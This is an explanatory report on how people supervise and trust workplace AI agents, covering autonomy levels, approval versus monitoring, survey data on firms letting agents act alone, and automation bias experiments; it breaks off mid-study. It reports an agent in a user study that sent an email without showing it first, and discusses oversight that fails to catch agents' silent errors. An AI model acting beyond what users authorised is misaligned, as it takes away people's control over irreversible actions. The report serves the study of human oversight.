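# From Copilot to Autopilot: How Supervision and Trust Change as Workplace AI Gains Autonomy

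## What changes when workplace AI moves from advising to acting

Human supervision of workplace AI is everything people do to keep its errors from causing harm, such as reading its suggestions, approving its actions, watching it run and checking its finished work. Psychologists and engineers have studied how people supervise automation for more than four decades, at first in cockpits, power stations and process plants, where automatic controllers took over work that pilots and operators had done by hand. This kind of supervision reached ordinary offices with large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies first used these models to draft documents and answer questions. They now also connect them to email accounts, databases and payment systems, which lets the models change records or move money and leaves employees doing less of the work themselves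 and more checking.

A copilot is an AI assistant that suggests or drafts while a person decides and acts. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps, with or without a person's approval at each step. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web search, a file editor or a bank's payment interface. Copilots and agents can use the same model, so a buyer can't reliably tell from the model's name which one is on offer.

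Outside this report, the term "agent" is used more loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition and traces the disagreement back to the 1970s. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes independence. Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use, so a system that asks permission before every step could still qualify if it chooses the steps. This confusion causes practical problems. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people using agents were unsure what the agents could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they had to take over, and others hesitated to type any instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go in acting on it.

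### Autonomy is several settings

An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before it has to involve a person. Automation researchers have long described several dimensions of autonomy, though the term suggests a single scale and vendors often present it as one.

The standard account dates from 2000, when Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. A sales dashboard gathers and analyses figures but leaves the choice and the action to a manager. A spam filter does all four, reading the message, scoring it, picking a folder and moving the message there.

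The three researchers set out a ten-step scale for the function of choosing an action. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. In the middle, it suggests one option and carries it out if the human approves. One step up, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead, and at the step above that, the computer acts and then informs the human. At the top, it acts and ignores the human. Much of the present argument about AI agents concerns the few steps in the middle.

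*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names five levels of autonomy after the role left to the user. To illustrate them, it uses the same agent and the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and changes only the user's role.

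- **Operator.** The user plans and drives the work. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on demand or completes a line of code, and it executes nothing that the user has not called for or approved. Feng and colleagues place the "copilot" products here.
- **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the tasks. The user can see the agent's work throughout and can take any of it over.
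- **Consultant.** The agent plans and works over long stretches, and turns to the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no means of editing the output or taking control directly.
- **Approver.** The agent runs by itself and comes to the user only where it is stuck or where an action needs a sign-off.
- **Observer.** The user can watch the agent and switch it off, and does not otherwise steer it.

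People have less control the further down the list they are. An operator can do the work differently, a consultant can only ask for changes, an approver can say yes or no, and an observer can switch the AI off.

Feng and colleagues argue that these levels are a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can safely have high autonomy if its task is simple and well-bounded. They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends largely on the tools the agent can use. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without anyone watching has high autonomy and low agency. A company can therefore limit when an agent acts alone and, separately, what it can access, though people tend to see these as a single control.

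The argument that an agent's autonomy can be designed separately from its capability is convincing. In practice the two rise together, because a firm that buys a better agent will be tempted to supervise it less. The software doesn't require this, though; it results from how firms behave and what they budget for.

### One invoice under four arrangements

For example, a company might use an AI agent to process several hundred supplier invoices a week. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, works out what the company owes and prepares a payment. One morning, a fraudster sends an invoice for €4,800 in the name of a regular supplier. The goods arrived and the amount is right, but the fraudster has changed the bank account number, and the agent does not catch it. What happens next depends on how much the company lets the agent do without a person's approval.

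Suppose first that the agent only suggests payments. An accounts clerk reads its recommendation to pay €4,800 and then makes the payment herself. She is the first person who can see the error, and she can catch it before any money moves. She has good evidence for it, because the invoice is open in front of her and so is the supplier's file, which still shows the old account number. But nothing stops her from copying the new number straight from the agent's suggestion. This arrangement also takes the most labour, because she handles every payment by hand.

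If the agent pays after approval, the clerk still reviews the payment first and can stop it until she clicks to approve. But she now relies on a summary prepared by the same system whose mistakes she is supposed to find. It shows the supplier's name, the sum, and a note that the order and the delivery match, all of which is true. If the screen also flags a changed account number, she can easily catch the problem. Otherwise, she would have to open the original invoice and the supplier's file to find it, and nothing in the summary would prompt her to.

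When the agent pays by itself, the clerk monitors a screen of scrolling payments, with running totals and an alert for unusual amounts. A payment of €4,800 to a familiar name doesn't trigger the alert. She may still be the first to notice the problem, but whether she can stop the payment depends on when it goes out. If the company holds its payments and releases them together at five o'clock, she has until then, but with an instant transfer she has only seconds. She also hasn't worked on the invoice herself, which makes a failure harder to spot and handle. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

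Under the last arrangement, the agent pays and an auditor examines a sample of payments at the end of the month. The first person to learn of the error may then be the real supplier, who calls to ask where the money is. The auditor has more evidence than anyone else in the example, including the bank statement, the agent's log and the supplier's complaint, and has time to read it, but can no longer stop the payment. The company can ask its bank to recall the money, which works only if the fraudster has left it in the account. The company can still use the audit to protect later payments, for instance by adding a rule that the agent must stop whenever an account number changes.

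Two terms from the study of automation and weapons describe these cases. A human is in the loop when the process cannot continue without that person's decision, and on the loop when it runs by itself but the person can interrupt it. A practical way to tell them apart is to see whether the process continues while the clerk is away.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the payment | Who carries it out | If nobody looks | Position of the human |
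|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Clerk | Clerk | No payment | In the loop |
| Approval | Clerk, from the agent's proposal | Agent | No payment | In the loop |
| Monitoring | Agent | Agent | Payment goes out | On the loop |
| Later audit | Agent | Agent | Payment goes out | Neither, for that payment |

If a clerk overlooks a payment, it is delayed when the clerk is in the loop and goes through when the clerk is on the loop. The same test applies to the limited-time veto, a hybrid case from the ten-step scale. An agent that announces a payment and waits an hour for objections appears to seek approval, but it treats silence as consent, so the clerk is on the loop. The test does not detect a clerk who approves everything without reading, and who is therefore formally in the loop but adds no protection.

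The table also shows why neither scheme is enough by itself. The four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens do not distinguish monitoring from later audit, because the agent gathers, analyses, chooses and pays in both. They differ in when a person checks the payment, which determines whether anyone can still stop it. The five user roles of Feng and colleagues capture more of this difference, but the term "approver" can mislead. A clerk who signs off every payment is not an approver in their sense, because their approver hears only about selected cases. By their account, an agent that must consult someone before each action has low autonomy.

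Real companies mix the arrangements. The firm in the example might audit payments under €500, monitor those up to €10,000, and require approval for anything larger and for payments of any size to a changed bank account. The firm could not give a single autonomy level for its invoice agent, though survey researchers ask for one.

### Where large firms stand

According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, between 54% and 59% of 3,600 business decision-makers said that the AI systems their teams use can act within defined rules without routine review or can finish whole processes with no human approval. The share varied by type of AI and was highest for chatbots and virtual agents and lowest for standalone generative tools, which write text or code. The research firm Vanson Bourne interviewed the decision-makers, all from companies with more than $500 million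 in annual revenue, in August and September 2026 for Avanade, a consultancy that specialises in Microsoft technology.

That answer joins two different permissions. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* gives part of the breakdown for generative AI. Across all markets, 19% of respondents said it completes defined processes from end to end without routine approval, and 29% said their organisation requires explicit approval before it acts. If the categories match, about 35% of respondents fall under the milder description of acting within rules, which could equally mean an agent that pays small invoices alone or a chatbot that answers customers from an agreed list. The survey's five types of AI also include robotic process automation, software that repeats a fixed script of clicks and entries. Such scripts ran without review long before language models existed, so a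 figure of 56% for them does not show a new willingness to let AI decide.

Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), a large Indian IT company, asked a similar group a narrower question and got a much lower number. TCS (2026) surveyed 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries, at organisations with revenues from $500 million to more than $20 billion. Only 10% of the organisations let AI agents carry out decisions without human approval across multiple functions or business areas, and 9% of the executives reported agents that can securely coordinate work across the company's applications. Lagonsin (2026), in *TCS study finds AI productivity gains but trust gap*, contrasts these figures with the 84% of executives who rank productivity as the main benefit of their AI spending.

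The two surveys are consistent with each other. A firm where one agent pays small invoices without approval and all the others ask first would count in Avanade's majority but not in the TCS tenth. Avanade's respondents also described only their own teams, while the TCS question covered a practice that had spread across several parts of the organisation. The headline on the TCS press release exaggerates the contrast by describing AI as acting "without human oversight", when the question was about approval. A clerk who monitors an agent's payments without approving them is still overseeing it.

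Other surveys also show how much the wording affects the result. IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026) reports a Deloitte study of 3,500 business leaders, in which 40% of organisations let AI decide or act without human approval "to some or a moderate extent". In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions, but 21% let them initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. Depending on the question, the share of "firms that let AI act alone" can be almost any value between a tenth and three fifths.

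All these figures measure permission, which is different from trust, a person's expectation that the system will do what is needed in an uncertain situation. Avanade's own data show a gap between the two, and competition can push managers to allow AI they do not much trust. Help Net Security reports that 87% of the decision-makers want faster authorisation for AI projects in order to stay competitive, and that 91% of the same people think their company needs more effective ways of approving, monitoring and controlling AI.

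EY asked whether organisations trusted agents to act on financial transactions without prior human approval. Among those that reported monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents, 54% did, compared with 33% of the rest. The first group made up only 6% of respondents, so the overall share must be close to a third. That is well above the 21% who let agents initiate transactions, and even those transactions may still need human approval. So more organisations seem to trust agents with payments than let them initiate any, the reverse of the pattern in Avanade's data. EY warns that its findings are correlations, so better controls may increase trust, or firms that already trust agents more may buy better controls. HFS Research's *Take 5 Report* (2026), a small poll of 101 executives in the US and Canada, points to more caution about autonomy in general. In it, 50% picked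 copilots as the most reliable AI in use, 46% picked agents under human oversight, and 20% picked autonomous agents. None of these surveys measured how often the systems erred, so none can establish whether the trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches the system's actual reliability on the task.

Avanade, TCS, Deloitte and EY all sell AI services, so they also have a commercial interest in reporting a wide gap between ambition and control that they can offer to close. Avanade's chief executive used the results to argue that companies should replace their business models with AI rather than improve them. The executive in charge of AI at TCS said that the next stage would focus on guardrails and enterprise controls. These interests are no reason to think the percentages are false, but they are a reason to consider the percentages separately from the companies' interpretations.

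The respondents are a weaker point than the sponsors because managers reported what they believe is running, and they may be wrong. *Deutsche Unternehmen überschätzen ihre KI-Reife*, ap Verlag's German account of the Avanade survey, reports that 75% of respondents worldwide agreed that their company presents itself as more advanced in AI than it is. According to Help Net Security, 25% of the firms that had deployed AI quickly reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions, and a manager who has lost track of an agent's permissions cannot report them accurately. Help Net Security also says that some 45% of respondents believed that their people use AI output without checking whether it is accurate or suitable. Such a team may have a person assigned to review the AI's work who doesn't check it when busy.

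Letting agents act alone would be less worrying if firms could reliably step in, but many may not be able to. In the EY survey, 65% said they can halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and 52% apply live monitoring to most or all of their agents. Among executives polled by HFS Research, 59% can quickly detect that AI is not performing as expected, but only 23% can routinely stop it from taking a wrong action. In the invoice clerk example, a firm that can see a bad payment but cannot stop it is only auditing that payment, even if it watches in real time. In the EY survey, 99% of organisations had at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that required someone to intervene or repair the result, though the survey did not measure severity. Among those that reported an incorrect action by an agent, 77% of the better-equipped organisations had stopped every such action before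 it took effect, compared with 62% of the others.

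## What calibrated trust means and how it rises and falls

To find out whether employees trust an AI agent too much, a company has to compare how well they expect it to perform with how well it does. Engineers developed the vocabulary for that comparison while studying pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, and *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) combined it with research on trust between people. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that matters when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something, and reliance as a behaviour, such as leaving an autopilot engaged or approving a payment without opening the invoice.

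Trust influences how much people rely on a machine but does not fully determine it. Lee and See note that operators may trust a machine but not use it because they have no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An accounts clerk with 200 payments waiting may approve them all despite doubting the agent that prepared them, and a colleague who trusts the agent completely may still open every invoice because the auditors require it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation (r = 0.425) between how much people said they relied on an AI adviser and how often they followed its advice. The self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a staff survey about trust is weak evidence of what the staff do.

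People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give examples of both. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), had already named these failures misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can make people monitor badly or bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and frequent false alarms are a common cause.

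False alarms can easily outnumber correct ones when the event is rare. Suppose 10 in 1,000 payments are fraudulent, and an alarm flags nine of them along with 5% of the legitimate ones. It goes off nearly 60 times, and about 50 of those alarms are false. A clerk who learns to dismiss the alarm is responding sensibly to most of what she sees, but she will also dismiss the nine correct warnings.

Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for its effect on the people who work with it. The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the automation. The term is useful because the other two can sound as if the operator were always at fault.

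### When trust matches the system

Lee and See describe two kinds of poorly calibrated trust: overtrust, which exceeds a system's capabilities and may lead to misuse, and distrust, which falls short of them and may lead to disuse.

However, trust that matches a system's average accuracy can still be too high for some tasks. Suppose the invoice agent handles 900 typed invoices with 99% accuracy and 100 handwritten ones with 70% accuracy. It makes nine errors on the typed invoices and 30 on the handwritten ones, so it is right 96.1% of the time overall. A clerk who expects it to be right on 96% of invoices of either kind has calibrated trust in the agent as a whole, but she badly overtrusts it on the handwritten invoices, where more than three quarters of its errors occur.

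Her trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because it attaches to the whole system rather than to particular functions. If she learned that handwriting causes trouble but lowered her expectation there only to 93%, her trust would have some specificity but still lack resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, the extent to which trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next. This is hard to achieve with office agents because a vendor can replace the underlying model overnight, and the clerk's earlier experience was then with a different system.

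Lee and See sort the information that trust should rest on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is the automation's current and past record of achieving the operator's goals. Process is how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that purpose.

In the invoice fraud, the agent's record would have been little help to the clerk, since few earlier invoices had carried a false account number. Knowing its process would have helped her more. The agent compared invoices with orders and deliveries but did not compare account numbers with the supplier's file, and if she had known that, she would have known where to look. Knowing its purpose would have helped in the same way, because the company had bought it to match documents and nobody had designed it to detect fraud. Lee and See add that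 trust can be quite stable when it has several grounds but fragile when it has only one. Someone who knows an agent only by its record can't easily tell whether a failure is a one-off or the result of a lasting weakness.

### Measuring reliance on advice

With a copilot, researchers can test directly whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice. They have a person answer a question alone, show the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes an approach that yields two rates:

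- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases in which the person started out wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the correct answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases in which the person started out right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the correct answer.

Suppose a clerk judges whether each of 100 invoices is payable, and then sees an AI's verdict. They agree on 70, which can't be used to measure her reliance because the advice only confirms what she already thought. The AI is right on 20 of the others, and she switches to its verdict on 12 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. She is right on the remaining 10 and keeps her answer on seven, so her relative self-reliance is 70%. If she always deferred to the AI, her relative AI reliance would be 100% and her relative self-reliance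 0%. Always ignoring it would reverse those figures.

The two rates are only informative together. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested explanations that included examples. People who saw them switched to correct advice more often than people who saw explanations listing the features behind the AI's output, but kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise, and the first could be anything from 0.3% to 32.9%. The simplest reading is that the examples made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right.

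In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people corrected wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The overall score alone would have hidden that explanations did not measurably help people tell good advice from bad. According to the review, researchers have done little to establish whether such measures are valid across domains.

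### Judging the supervisor of an agent

A clerk who hands invoices to an agent does not first work out each payment herself, because the company would then gain little from the agent. So when she approves a wrong payment, nobody can tell whether she would have made the same mistake without the agent's proposal. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can't be calculated in this case, because both require knowing the answer she gave before seeing the proposal.

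Researchers can instead count what a reviewer stops. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions or errors the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the reviewer stops. A company that wants to use these rates has to avoid substituting the approval rate, which is more convenient because its software probably logs it already.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Anna and Ben each review all of them, and each rejects 30.

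| Reviewer | Approval rate | Harmful actions stopped | Catch rate | Harmless actions stopped | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 97% | 9 of 10 | 90% | 21 of 990 | 2.1% |
| Ben | 97% | 0 of 10 | 0% | 30 of 990 | 3.0% |

Ben's result is no better than chance. Someone who rejected 30 actions at random would also miss all 10 harmful ones about three times in four. A manager can't tell Ben from Anna by their approval rates. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of these actions, only one percentage point less than a reviewer who approves everything without reading it. A rise from 97% to 99% could therefore mean that a reviewer has improved or has nearly stopped reading.

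The catch rate also has drawbacks. To compute it, the company must know which actions were harmful, either because the harm came to light later or because someone planted test cases. Harmful actions are also rare, so the rate is based on few cases. Anna caught nine out of ten, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

A low catch rate also doesn't show its cause. Ben may trust the agent too much, or he may distrust it but lack the time, evidence or knowledge to find what is wrong. His 30 rejections suggest that he was at least trying. The catch rate measures how well supervision works, which depends on more than calibrated trust.

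### How trust changes with experience

A person's trust in a system shifts as its successes and failures accumulate. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple model of how this happens. It keeps two running totals for each person, α for good experience and β for bad, and predicts trust on a scale from 0 to 1 as the good total's share of both:

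trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight to β. The weights can differ from each other and from person to person. The starting totals represent the person's attitude before the first task. (α and β are the parameters of a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the range from 0 to 1, and the fraction is its average.)

Suppose a clerk starts with both totals at 2. Each success adds 1 and each failure adds 5, though these weights are only illustrative.

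| Point in the agent's record | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 50 successes | 52 | 2 | 0.96 |
| After one failure | 52 | 7 | 0.88 |
| After 20 more successes | 72 | 7 | 0.91 |

After one failure, twenty successes aren't enough to bring her trust back to 0.96. That would take 130, although any extra scrutiny she applied after the failure would probably fade much sooner. If the agent had failed on its first task, her trust would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.22, a much larger drop than after fifty successes, because each new event moves her trust less as the totals grow.

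Guo and Yang chose this form because it fits earlier experimental findings that trust at any moment depends on trust just before it, that failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and that trust settles with repeated use. They tested it on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission, steering four drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. An automatic threat detector, which was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, assisted them. Participants rated their trust after every trial, and for most of them a failure did affect trust more than a success.

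The model's typical error was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. But it relied on participants' own ratings, using each person's first 10 and then one more every 10 trials. Its error rose to 0.085 when the ratings came only every 25 trials. A company could not expect to estimate its employees' trust from an agent's log alone.

The model also fitted some people much better than others. Guo and Yang distinguish "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust follows the pattern in the table, from "oscillators", whose trust swings widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stays low. Four of the 39 participants reported very low trust almost all the time. These proportions are a poor guide to an office, because the study had so few people and each did only about an hour of drone work. Still, colleagues who see the same record may end up with different levels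 of trust.

A tendency to trust automation doesn't necessarily make someone a worse supervisor. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman with automation whose reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to the system, though they say this needs more research.

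The Beta model also has a consequence for calibration. If a system's reliability r stays constant, and a success has weight w_s and a failure weight w_f, trust eventually settles at:

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

For an imperfect system, this equals r only when the two weights are the same. With the clerk's weights and an agent that is right 90% of the time, her trust settles at 0.64, so she would distrust the agent however long she worked with it.

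That result assumes that she learns at once whether each task succeeded, a limitation Guo and Yang acknowledge. In office work she often won't, because many of an agent's mistakes are silent errors, in which the work looks complete and passes the visible checks. Suppose the agent is still right 90% of the time, but the clerk notices only one failure in ten and counts the rest as successes. Out of every 100 tasks she now counts 99 successes and one failure, and her trust settles at 0.95, which is too high. If she noticed two failures in ten, it would settle at 0.91, very close to the agent's actual success rate, but only by coincidence.

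The clerk judges failure equally harshly in all these cases, so whether she ends up distrusting or overtrusting the agent depends on how many of its failures she learns about. A firm that wants calibrated trust therefore has to make sure people find out how the agent's work turned out, which may help more than telling them to be careful. The model describes how much people trust the agent, not how much they should, so it can't be used to determine how many successes would justify giving the agent more autonomy.

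### Giving up on a system that errs

People seem to hold mistakes against a machine more than against a person. In five studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had participants forecast either how well business students had done compared with their classmates or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Four of the studies varied whether participants first saw forecasts from a statistical model, a human, both or neither, with the true results shown alongside any forecasts. In the fifth, everyone saw both. Participants then chose whether the model's or the human's future forecasts would determine their bonus. The human was the participant in most of the studies and a stranger in one.

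The model was the better choice every time. Human forecasters' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in those about airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and the human perform, and 610 of them (82%) saw the model do better. This group was still among the least likely to choose it. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at people who had seen the model do better, the effect held in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison but was not statistically significant in the fourth.

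The confidence ratings show the double standard. In the first study, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.49 for people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own forecasts, which were worse than the model's, did not reliably change people's confidence in themselves. In terms of the Beta model, people gave more weight to the forecasting model's failures than to their own.

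People can reject a model even when they overtrust it, as one of the airline studies shows. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked only six perfectly. Those who had watched the model still expected about 15. By Lee and See's definition, they overtrusted the model even after seeing it err, yet many of them chose a human forecaster who was worse. Calibrated trust in a system isn't enough to decide whether to use it, because the decision also depends on how good the alternative is. For example, a firm that drops an invoice agent for getting 4% of payments wrong has made a mistake if its clerks get 6% wrong.

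Later work narrows the finding. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, even though they could not see how the algorithm worked. Consistent with this, people in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies who had not yet seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human. People seem to place considerable trust in algorithms at first and withdraw it once they see errors. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use an algorithm when its errors go unseen. This suggests that overtrust may be the more likely problem with an agent that makes silent errors.

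People's willingness to use a system also depends on how much control they have over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found over three further studies that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. A copilot's user can nearly always edit a draft, while someone who approves an agent's actions may only be able to accept or reject them. This evidence suggests that the approver might give up on the agent sooner after a visible mistake. However, these studies did not involve agents, and participants were free to choose whether to use the algorithm. An employee whose firm has adopted an agent usually can't stop using it, so distrust is more likely to lead to needless rejections or to someone quietly redoing the work by hand. Being able to edit also doesn't in itself improve calibration, because it makes people more willing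 to use a system whether or not the system deserves it.

### Trust in advice and trust in action

Forecasts and threat alerts leave the action to a person. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied what happens to trust when the same system both advises and acts. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. They rated each task from 1 to 5.

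| Task | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.80 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.70 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 | 4.70 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 4.30 |
| Check which file is ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 | 4.80 |

Students trusted the agent least in the email task, where their wish to approve its actions was also far stronger than in any other task. The agent sent the message without showing it to them first, and all 20 named this as a risk. One had explicitly told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but would not have authorised the action.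 A milder version appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without mentioning it.

The submission check had the highest stakes of the five tasks, since a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of graded work. Yet students felt the least need to approve it, so high stakes alone do not explain the pattern. The agent only identified a file, and the student still decided whether to submit it. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that two properties of the email mattered: nobody could take it back, and another person would read it. They concede that their design cannot separate these properties from each other or from other differences between the tasks.

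The findings also call for caution because all the students did the tasks in the same order and the study tested only one agent. Much of the students' reaction was to that agent sending the email without a preview. They also thought the agent had done worst on the email, so some of the lost trust may reflect poorer work. Pochampally and colleagues describe trust as "calibrated per task", but they did not measure how reliable the agent was on each task. They found what Lee and See call functional specificity, but it is unknown whether the trust was calibrated.

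Even so, the same people using the same agent in the same session trusted its recommendation considerably more than its email. An employer should not assume that staff who have been happy with a copilot's drafts for a year will be comfortable when it starts sending them. Their comfort would not be good evidence that the change is safe either, because a year of good drafts is little indication of whether the system will pick the right recipient or moment to send.

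The students also showed a much clearer wish to be asked than to check the result by hand. They rated their wish to check highest for the email, at 3.80, and between 3.15 and 3.65 for the other tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant.

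## Why people accept wrong advice from automated systems

Having the final decision, as the students did with OpenClaw's recommendations, protects people only if they notice when the advice is wrong, and they often don't. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. It affects even copilot users, who could in principle reject every mistake.

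The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In the invoice example, the clerk makes a commission error if she copies the fraudster's account number from the copilot's suggestion. If the copilot only marks suspicious invoices, and she pays this one because it is unmarked, she makes an omission error. She could compare the suggested account number with the file, but nothing draws her attention to an unmarked invoice.

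### Errors with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to the NASA research centre that supported her work, describes an experiment she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty undergraduates completed eight simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, which happened 100 times.

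Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response to each. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right, so anyone who checked them could have avoided every error.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
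|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students who had no aid and knew they had to watch for themselves. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six, and 23% followed all of them.

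Even so, the students did better with the aid than without it. It added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and led to about six fewer on the other 12. If a mistake on one of those 12 events had been more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the 88, the aid would have done more harm than good. A company that judges a copilot by overall accuracy could easily overlook this.

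The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average they estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so lowering people's opinion of a system won't necessarily make them check it. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map followed more wrong instructions (r = 0.66). The correlation can't establish which came first, since students may have formed this view after relying on the aid.

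Skitka then tested several ways to reduce the errors, using 144 other students who worked alone or in pairs. Working in pairs made no measurable difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Students who had this training followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training.

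### Attention as the cause

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed such experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and traced the errors largely to how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks must choose what to check. If an aid is usually right, most checks find nothing wrong, so the person checks less. They then catch fewer mistakes, so the aid seems more reliable than it is and they have reason to check even less. On this account, automation bias overlaps with complacency, which means checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Some people look at evidence that contradicts the aid without taking it in.

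Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. This makes sense if the cause is inattention, because an expert's knowledge helps only when she examines the case closely enough to use it. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent the bias. Skitka's results suggest a slightly milder conclusion, since the training in her study cut commission errors by a third.

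The attentional account may also explain why the training did not reduce omission errors. A trained student could check each instruction by glancing at one gauge. Catching an unannounced event required watching every gauge continuously, which would defeat much of the purpose of having the aid.

### A larger test on office work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 people on a task much closer to a clerk's work of checking documents than to pressing buttons in a flight simulator. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite the experiment in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of AI risks written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

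Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure and the question of whether it was correct "according to the AI". The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to reject it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a bonus if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

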